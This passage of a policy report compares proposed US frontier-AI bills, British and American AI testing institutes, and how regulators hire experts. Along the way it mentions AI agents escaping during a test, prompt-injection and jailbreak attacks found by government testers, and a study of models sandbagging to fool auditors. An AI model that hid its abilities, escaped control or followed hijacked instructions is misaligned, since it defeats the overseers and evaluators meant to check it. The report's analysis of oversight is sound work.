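That version also gave licensed verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess. Victims could sue over death or serious injury only if a verifier's willful misconduct had caused it, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Some protection may be necessary, given how the credit rating agencies reacted to tougher liability in 2010. But a verifier that is paid by developers and faces little risk of being sued by victims would have good reason to be lenient. The July bill's main safeguard was a yearly GAO report on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

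Under SAFE, officials would do the testing instead. They would work inside AI companies, rather like the NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and would test a model before the company's own staff could use it. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue without showing which engineer made a mistake.

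The most unusual part of SAFE would let CAISI make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs it uses. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can enforce a ban on self-improving AI without defining the term. Lorica asks, for instance, whether a coding agent that improves a training program would count. SAFE partly avoids this problem, because officials can measure computing power and check whether a person approved an experiment. A limit on the growth of capabilities would be much harder to apply, since developers and officials would first have to agree on how to measure capabilities.

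MONITOR is the only one of the three bills that would make approval a general condition of release. In September, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). SAFE comes closer to that idea than his own bill, which relies on private verification organisations, although SAFE's monitors would work for the government.

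### One model under each bill

Suppose a large developer trains a model that is very good at finding unknown flaws in hospital software. Its researchers want to use the model immediately to help build the next one, and the company plans a public release two months later.

Under FRONTIER, the developer would follow its own risk framework and have a verification organisation assess the model. The verifier might conclude that the safeguards are poor, but there would be no federal standard for the model to fail. The commerce secretary would have to decide whether the danger justified an emergency order, which the July version allows against "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials might reasonably disagree about whether a model that could disrupt some hospitals meets that test.

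Under MONITOR, a verifier would also assess the model, but the developer could not release it until officials approved it. If the evidence about the hospital software was unclear, they could withhold approval. The developer would therefore have to show that the model was safe enough, whereas under FRONTIER the government would need a reason to intervene.

SAFE would have an effect earlier because government evaluators would test the model before the researchers could use it. The company might therefore have to fix its safeguards two months before the planned launch. CAISI could also require people to supervise the model's work on its successor. If the model still failed to meet the standards, the commerce secretary could block its release.

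Testing before internal use would have been the most relevant protection in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI's agents escaped long before any launch. But they escaped during a test, so requiring more tests would not have been enough. SAFE's evaluators might have noticed the irregularities OpenAI saw in May if they could read the activity logs and had the authority to stop an experiment.

### What could happen in eighteen months

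The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after enactment.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one score. Its publisher, Epoch AI, estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise 21 points during the delay between Congress passing SAFE and SAFE fully covering new models. That is slightly more than the 20-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch reported in November 2026 that the newest record was above the earlier trend, so the rise could be larger.

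During those 18 months, the secretary could halt a model but would not yet have SAFE's evaluators or standards to help judge whether the halt was justified. The secretary would have to rely on CAISI's existing tests, intelligence agencies and whatever the developer chose to share. The Commerce Department had similarly limited information when it acted against Fable 5 in June 2026.

The delay is reasonable because the government would need to hire evaluators and write the standards, and 18 months is already ambitious for that. But Congress does not have to delay every requirement. California's SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it, and the July version of FRONTIER required a confidential channel for incident reports within 180 days. SAFE could begin with incident reports and access for evaluators, since neither depends on a finished safety standard.

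On this timetable, the full system would start 19 days before the next president takes office. This creates another risk, because Trump's appointees would write the standards and their successors would decide how strictly to enforce them.

### What Sunstein's commission could keep after *Slaughter*

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, would prefer a separate agency. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) proposes five commissioners, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view than a single head. The commission could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules and impose fines. It might also have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in secret and public versions. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models or take its funding from AI companies.

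Sunstein thinks such a commission should ideally be independent, to reduce political pressure, but that Congress probably can't make it independent after *Slaughter*. He suggests that the president could instead promise publicly not to fire commissioners without cause. No court would enforce that promise, and the next president would not have made it. It might make a dismissal more embarrassing, but a president who wanted to control the commission could break it. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also called for an independent agency, which faces the same constitutional obstacle.

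*Slaughter* leaves most of the rest of Sunstein's design intact. Congress can still choose five members over one, and it can still require the commission to explain its rules and defend them in court. Sunstein also wisely proposes giving the commission explicit power to issue emergency orders, so that it doesn't have to rely on the narrow "good cause" exception.

The three bills avoid the problem because they don't try to make the regulator independent. The president can already fire the commerce secretary at will, so *Slaughter* doesn't weaken them. But Congress created the Commerce Department to promote American business. A secretary who wanted American models to sell abroad would also have to decide whether they were too dangerous to release, a conflict much like the one that led Congress to abolish the AEC.

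Some checks outside the president's control are still possible. The GAO answers to Congress, so its reports on verifiers would not depend on the White House. The July version of FRONTIER also let state attorneys general who opted in enforce its penalties, and the president cannot fire them. If a future administration stopped enforcing the law, California or New York could still enforce it. State enforcement would work well only if Congress gave the states access to the confidential reports.

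### Would drug-style approval fit AI?

MONITOR resembles the US process for approving medicines. A drug company tests a new medicine on a few volunteers and then on larger groups of patients, usually comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA reviews the evidence, which takes about a year for a standard application, and the company may not sell the medicine until the agency approves it. Because a failed application can waste many years of work, companies plan their research around the evidence the FDA will want.

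In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-edited the volume on regulatory capture, and Carson Ezell examine whether FDA-style "approval regulation" would work for frontier models. They define it as a minimum set of required experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They see several reasons why simply copying the FDA model would suit AI badly.

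An AI model is harder to license than a drug, first because the product is harder to define. A pill contains the same molecule a year after approval, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. Researchers can also estimate how often a medicine causes liver damage, while nobody has a reliable probability for a catastrophe caused by AI. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, but a model that helps someone write a computer virus can harm people who never used the model. Finally, one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, so a regulator must decide which of them needs the licence.

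These objections are serious for MONITOR and also affect the other bills. SAFE handles the first better, because evaluators who stay inside a company can keep testing as a model changes. A licence could also cover a model together with its safeguards and tools, and require a new review after a major change. But the regulator would have to define "major change", and NuScale's experience suggests developers would dispute the definition.

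Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval, and think governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve their testing methods. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill follows roughly that order. If governments wait, though, the most capable models may appear before the tests are good enough to support a licence. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring approval only for dangers that testers already measure fairly well, such as hacking, and adding others later.

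### Objections to a federal AI regulator

Critics fear political abuse most, because an official who can block a model can ask for something in return for approving it. In September 2025, for example, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses ABC's stations, threatened broadcasters over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended his show for several days. A secretary of commerce could similarly press a developer to change how its chatbot discusses an election.

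Supporters can reply that officials already have this influence over AI companies, as the negotiations over GPT-5.6 showed, and that a statute could limit it. SAFE's sponsors promise due process and would restrict emergency orders to serious and immediate dangers. This reply works well for orders to halt, which officials would have to justify, but less well for MONITOR, because an official can punish a company just by delaying a decision. A deadline like the one De Mooy proposes for White House reviews would help here too.

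Another objection, from Stigler, is that regulation protects the largest firms from competition. Large firms could survive a wait for approval that bankrupted a smaller rival. FRONTIER's tiers address this by giving smaller developers fewer duties. An audit would also add little to the cost of training a frontier model, although a long delay could still ruin a developer. The concern is greater for developers who publish their models' weights, because they often earn little from a release and cannot recall it if a regulator later reverses its decision.

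The large companies' behaviour gives this objection only mixed support. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft. A company that wanted to keep rivals out would normally ask for a strict law. The episode suggests a simpler kind of industry influence, in which a company tries to keep the rules on itself light.

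Lorica and others would rather use existing laws in each industry. The FDA already reviews AI in medical devices, and bank supervisors examine how banks use it. These agencies know their industries, and a new regulator could contradict them. But they do not supervise general-purpose models that developers are still testing. The overlap within the Commerce Department is more troublesome. Unless Congress also limits the use of export controls, officials could avoid the new statute's safeguards by sending a developer a confidential letter, as they did to Anthropic.

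Judges may also read the new powers narrowly after *Loper Bright*. If Congress wrote only that a model must not pose an "unacceptable" risk, a court could read the phrase to cover less than the regulator thought. SAFE's power to limit the growth of capabilities is explicit but very broad, so a judge who shares Justice Gorsuch's concerns about delegation might ask what principle guides its use. The statute should name the dangers that justify a limit and let the regulator choose the measurements.

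The free speech objection applies mainly to approval before release. American courts are very suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that bars people from publishing something without official approval. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government may have more room to regulate what code does.

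A model's weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because no person can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. A licence based on whether a model can break into computers would therefore have a fair chance in court, but one based on whether its answers mislead or offend people would probably fail. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. Congress could write the same duties into an AI licensing law, which would also make it harder to delay licences for political reasons.

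### Prospects in the new Congress

Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. The least controversial part, putting CAISI into law, may be the easiest to pass. In June the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill by Obernolte to do this, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give CAISI a firmer legal basis, though that alone would not let it block a model.

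Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help all three proposals get hearings. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the sponsors will need many more Republicans than Maloy, the only one now backing any of the three. Lorica thinks proposals like these may struggle to become law but could become tests of candidates in the 2028 Democratic primary.

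## How public bodies recruit and keep AI experts

All three bills in Congress depend on people outside the AI companies being able to test frontier models well. Few people can do this, and many of them work for the companies. The NRC, the FAA, the SEC and the EU's AI Office all had legal powers but still ran short of specialists. Britain hired specialists first, starting in 2023, and has not yet given them any legal power over developers.

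### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a £100 million British government taskforce that started in 2023 and was chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. It opened as the AI Safety Institute that November and changed its name in February 2025. It is part of a government department, so ministers control its budget and priorities.

The AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By October 2026 it had over 100 technical specialists, according to Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The EU's AI Office has fewer than half as many people working on AI safety. The institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, and Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government AI body, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants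 US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The latest British Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, but that money must also cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

AISI pays above civil service scales through a "technical talent allowance". An advertisement reposted on the job site Jobijoba offered £145,000 at the top level, of which £68,770 was ordinary salary and the rest was the allowance. The institute's advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, AISI* offered between £85,000 and £135,000. AI companies pay far more, but they cannot offer researchers access to several competitors' unreleased models for testing.

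Many leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) came from organisations it now works with. AISI lists former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its interim director until 2026 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024 and its vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

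Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. However, it tells applicants that the usual security clearance requires two years of recent residence in Britain, and that the highest level usually requires ten. Most American civil service jobs are open only to citizens, which rules out a large share of the world's AI researchers.

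### What the tests changed

AISI tests models before and after release and passes its findings to the developers, who decide what to fix (*AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*). OpenAI and Anthropic published some examples in September 2025. AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards that keep ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic had given AISI early versions of its safeguards and restructured them because of one of the attacks AISI devised.

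AISI also measures how long its testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on many kinds of request. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI cannot take credit for all of the improvement, because developers were working on their safeguards anyway. Its testers eventually found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried.

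*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free program for running tests. Shared software makes it easier for one government to repeat another's test, which would help any regulator that did not want to rely on a developer's own results.

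### What happens when a developer says no

Several leading developers agreed in 2023 to let the British government test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not yet done so. Access improved later that year, and in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each signed a memorandum of understanding with the government. The memoranda describe cooperation but are not legally binding.

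In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. AISI could not fine Anthropic or delay the release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

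The White House dropped its request after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. The next day the British government said AISI was evaluating the latest models.

A British law requiring access might not have helped much. Anthropic would have had to choose between obeying it and obeying the American government, which had shown in June that it could use export controls to cut off foreign users overnight. Developers have good reason to cooperate with a testing body whose expert staff make it useful to them, but AISI also needs the consent of the developers' home country.

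### Britain's unfinished legal powers

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government was still struggling to agree on how far such rules should go, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

The UK government has since tried to add some powers over AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and energy companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government put forward the amendment on October 19, 2026, with the details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI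 companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and penalise those that refuse.

According to Smith, the clause would cover a developer if an energy company or data centre depended on its model, because the developer could then count as a critical supplier. The clause might therefore be a poor way to get access to a model that only its developer uses so far. Smith also worries that regulation will delay British access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so such a law cannot explain the British delays.

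On November 18 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, require incident reports or stop a release. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), notes that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when officials and a company disagree about safety. Twelve days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to pass the cyber bill. He offered AI companies an independent evaluation by AISI but did not say they would have to accept one.

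### CAISI, the smaller American counterpart

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Congress provided about $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024, a small fraction of AISI's budget, and it had only a few dozen staff. Like AISI, it had no power to require companies to let it test their models, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing before and after release.

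The institute changed quickly after President Trump returned to office. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and its staff did not join the American delegation that Vice President JD Vance led to an AI summit in Paris that month. Reports that NIST would fire about 500 employees on probation alarmed the institute's supporters, because so many of its staff were new. NIST eventually dismissed 73 across the agency. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on national security and foreign AI systems, and to resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad.

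The agreements with developers stayed in place, and the technical work continued. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over the user's session. OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks the model's instructions, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

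That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Such a large gap is unlikely to be an accident of the test. But CAISI answers to a department that promotes American business, so foreign governments may doubt its comparisons of American and Chinese products.

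CAISI's work in 2026 included testing GPT-5.6. The bills in Congress would give it much more to do, so it would need many more people than it has had so far.

### How large is the pay gap?

Most American civil servants cannot earn a salary above $197,200 in 2026, however scarce their skills. Agencies can get special approval to pay up to $253,100 for a critical post, but few use this power. AISI's top package of £145,000 is roughly equal to the ordinary American maximum.

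OpenAI gave its employees shares worth an average of about $1.5 million per person in 2025, according to an analysis *The Wall Street Journal* published that December. Those shares, which came on top of salaries, were worth more than seven times the ordinary federal pay maximum. Anthropic has advertised research engineering jobs with salaries above $300,000, not including shares.

No government will match what AI developers pay, but it may not have to. AISI's hiring shows that some researchers will accept much less for public work. Keeping them is harder, because the experience they gain from testing every major developer's models makes them more valuable to each developer.

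### Ways around the pay scale

**Special pay.** After hundreds of American savings banks failed in the 1980s, Congress let the main bank regulators set their own pay scales. The SEC got a similar power in 2002, and some of its staff now earn more than $250,000. Higher pay does little harm to independence, but it costs money and does not guarantee the right skills. The SEC investigators who failed to catch Bernard Madoff in 2006 were already on the higher scale.

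**Direct hiring.** Filling a US federal job takes about a hundred days on average. In December 2023 the government's personnel office let agencies hire AI specialists without the usual ranking of candidates, and agencies had recruited more than 200 by the summer of 2024. Skipping the ranking weakens a safeguard against favouritism. New recruits are also easy to dismiss, because federal employees have little job protection during their first year or two, when they are on probation. The Trump administration began its mass dismissals in February 2025 with employees on probation.

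**Fees.** An agency that charges the companies it regulates does not have to compete for taxpayers' money, but it may still be unable to spend the fees on higher salaries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges fees, yet it needed the ADVANCE Act to loosen its pay rules. A fee-funded AI regulator would depend on a few developers, so the law should let it raise the remaining developers' fees if one fails or merges with another.

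**Fixed terms.** The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, hires most of its program managers for three to five years, so its expertise is usually recent. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists who would serve for two years, mostly for $150,000 to $200,000. Technology companies agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards. This makes government work attractive to people early in their careers, but safety inspectors hired this way would be examining companies that might later employ them. A bank examiner may need years to learn when to distrust a manager's explanation, and a two-year inspector would leave before then.

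**Secondments.** Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, federal agencies can borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for up to four years. The person stays on the home institution's payroll and can earn more than a civil servant. Companies cannot lend staff under this law. This avoids the worst conflicts of interest but excludes most people who have recently trained frontier models. When a secondment ends, the agency loses the person's knowledge unless permanent staff have learned it.

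**National laboratories.** Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so the scientists there are not on the civil service pay scale. They also have security clearances and classified knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic and the department's nuclear security agency announced a classifier that distinguished dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. A private assessor without that knowledge could not easily have built it. But the laboratories also use AI companies' models for their own research, so they may not want to upset a supplier.

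**Advisory panels.** Outside experts cost little and can keep their main jobs, as the members of the EU's scientific panel do. But they have limited time, and a government can easily dismiss them. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

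A regulator can hire a specialist contractor to start work within weeks. In 2025 the EU's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for help with testing. But several of the best firms also work for AI developers, and much of what contractors learn stays with them rather than the regulator. The regulator still needs enough experts on staff to notice a poor test.

An AI regulator would probably combine several of these methods. Permanent staff on a special pay scale should make the decisions, because they are the hardest to influence and the most likely to remember earlier cases. Temporary experts and laboratories could provide up-to-date knowledge. AISI already works somewhat like this, although its leadership has changed several times in three years.

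### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

Officials who hope for a job in industry might treat companies gently, or they might be strict to show companies how well they know the rules. Researchers have found evidence of both.

Ed deHaan and colleagues tested the two ideas in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how tough each case was, for instance by whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant and whether criminal charges followed. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher than their colleagues, though a group based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. Ambitious lawyers may be both tougher and more likely to get good private jobs, so the study does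 not prove that the prospect of a job made them tough.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used about 35,000 career histories that current and former bank regulators had posted online. More regulators moved to banks when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what would be expected if they were trading leniency for jobs. The researchers think banks hire regulators for their knowledge of complicated rules. That still gives officials a bad incentive, since complicated rules make their knowledge more valuable. The study also found that regulators, especially the better educated, were leaving sooner than in the past.

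In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), the same three economists and Sumit Agarwal compared state and federal examiners who take turns inspecting the same banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The economists attributed part of the difference to state officials' concern for the local economy and found no sign that examiners' hopes of getting a bank job explained it.

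Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Examiners also granted more patents to other likely employers, such as firms near where they had studied. Other inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests that some should not have been granted.

In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao used payroll records to study a restriction on senior American officials. Those who earn above a certain salary must wait a year before contacting their former agency on behalf of a new employer. An unusual number of officials earned just less than that amount, especially in agencies that often deal with high-paying industries. They were apparently giving up part of a raise to avoid the restriction if they changed jobs.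 These officials also wrote fewer rules, and their rules cost companies less.

These results may differ because the jobs are different. An SEC lawyer fights a case in public against experienced opponents, so weak work is easy to see. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people check. An AI evaluator who writes confidential reports would be more like the patent examiner, so a regulator should have a second team repeat some evaluations and should rotate its staff between developers.

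A long ban on joining AI companies would be a blunter solution. It would reassure the public, but a researcher who spends a year away from frontier models falls behind, and good candidates might refuse the job. Conflicts of interest also arise among people much more senior than evaluators. In September 2026 the chair of a British parliamentary committee, Chi Onwurah, asked why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a lobbying role at Anthropic and remain chair of a public agency that funds AI research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Forbidding anyone to hold both jobs at once would be easy and would not keep any engineer out of government.

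### Why good staff are not enough

Expertise in AI goes out of date quickly, and an expert who left a developer two years ago has missed several generations of models. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared models' hacking skills and found that leading open models, which anyone can download, were about four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If a new closed model turns out to be dangerous, officials may have only half a year before people can download something similar.

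Outsiders also see only part of what a developer knows. AISI usually tests a nearly finished model for a few weeks, while the developer has the training records, the failed versions and the logs of how its own staff use the model. Even an excellent government tester would have missed the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in without such logs, and only a law can guarantee access to them.

Tests also need replacing as models improve. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent. A test that every model passes cannot show which one is more dangerous. Writing a harder one takes experts months, because they have to build realistic computer networks and check that people can complete the tasks.

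A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI researchers and colleagues divided into two teams. One prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities. The other could question the models, study their internal workings and train them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were hiding something. Real models may be easier to catch, since nobody has trained them to fool an auditor. But the result is a serious concern for a licensing system, because a developer or regulator could honestly approve a model that had concealed a dangerous skill.

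AISI's directors acknowledged in a letter to Burnham, published on November 30, 2026, that today's safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A regulator can still require secure computers, activity logs and a working off switch, because none of these depends on measuring a model's abilities exactly.

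### Could AI help a regulator keep up?

AI tools can already do some of this work. Two British pilot projects used frontier models to find and help fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A testing body could use similar tools to attack a developer's safeguards continuously, while its staff concentrate on the strangest results. AI could also read every incident report and look for patterns, which was nobody's job at the NRC before the Three Mile Island accident.

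AI could help less with rulemaking. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. A model can summarize thousands of comments and draft a preamble in minutes, but officials still have to choose between competing interests, wait for White House review and defend their reasons in court. If the model's output cites a nonexistent study or misstates a comment and officials miss the error, a judge may throw out the rule.

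The best tools also come from the companies an AI regulator would oversee. A developer's model might miss the same faults in its successor that the developer missed, and the developer could learn what inspectors were looking for from the questions they typed. Running several companies' models on the government's own computers would reduce both risks. Foreign regulators could also suddenly lose their tools if the United States restricted a model, as it did with Fable 5.
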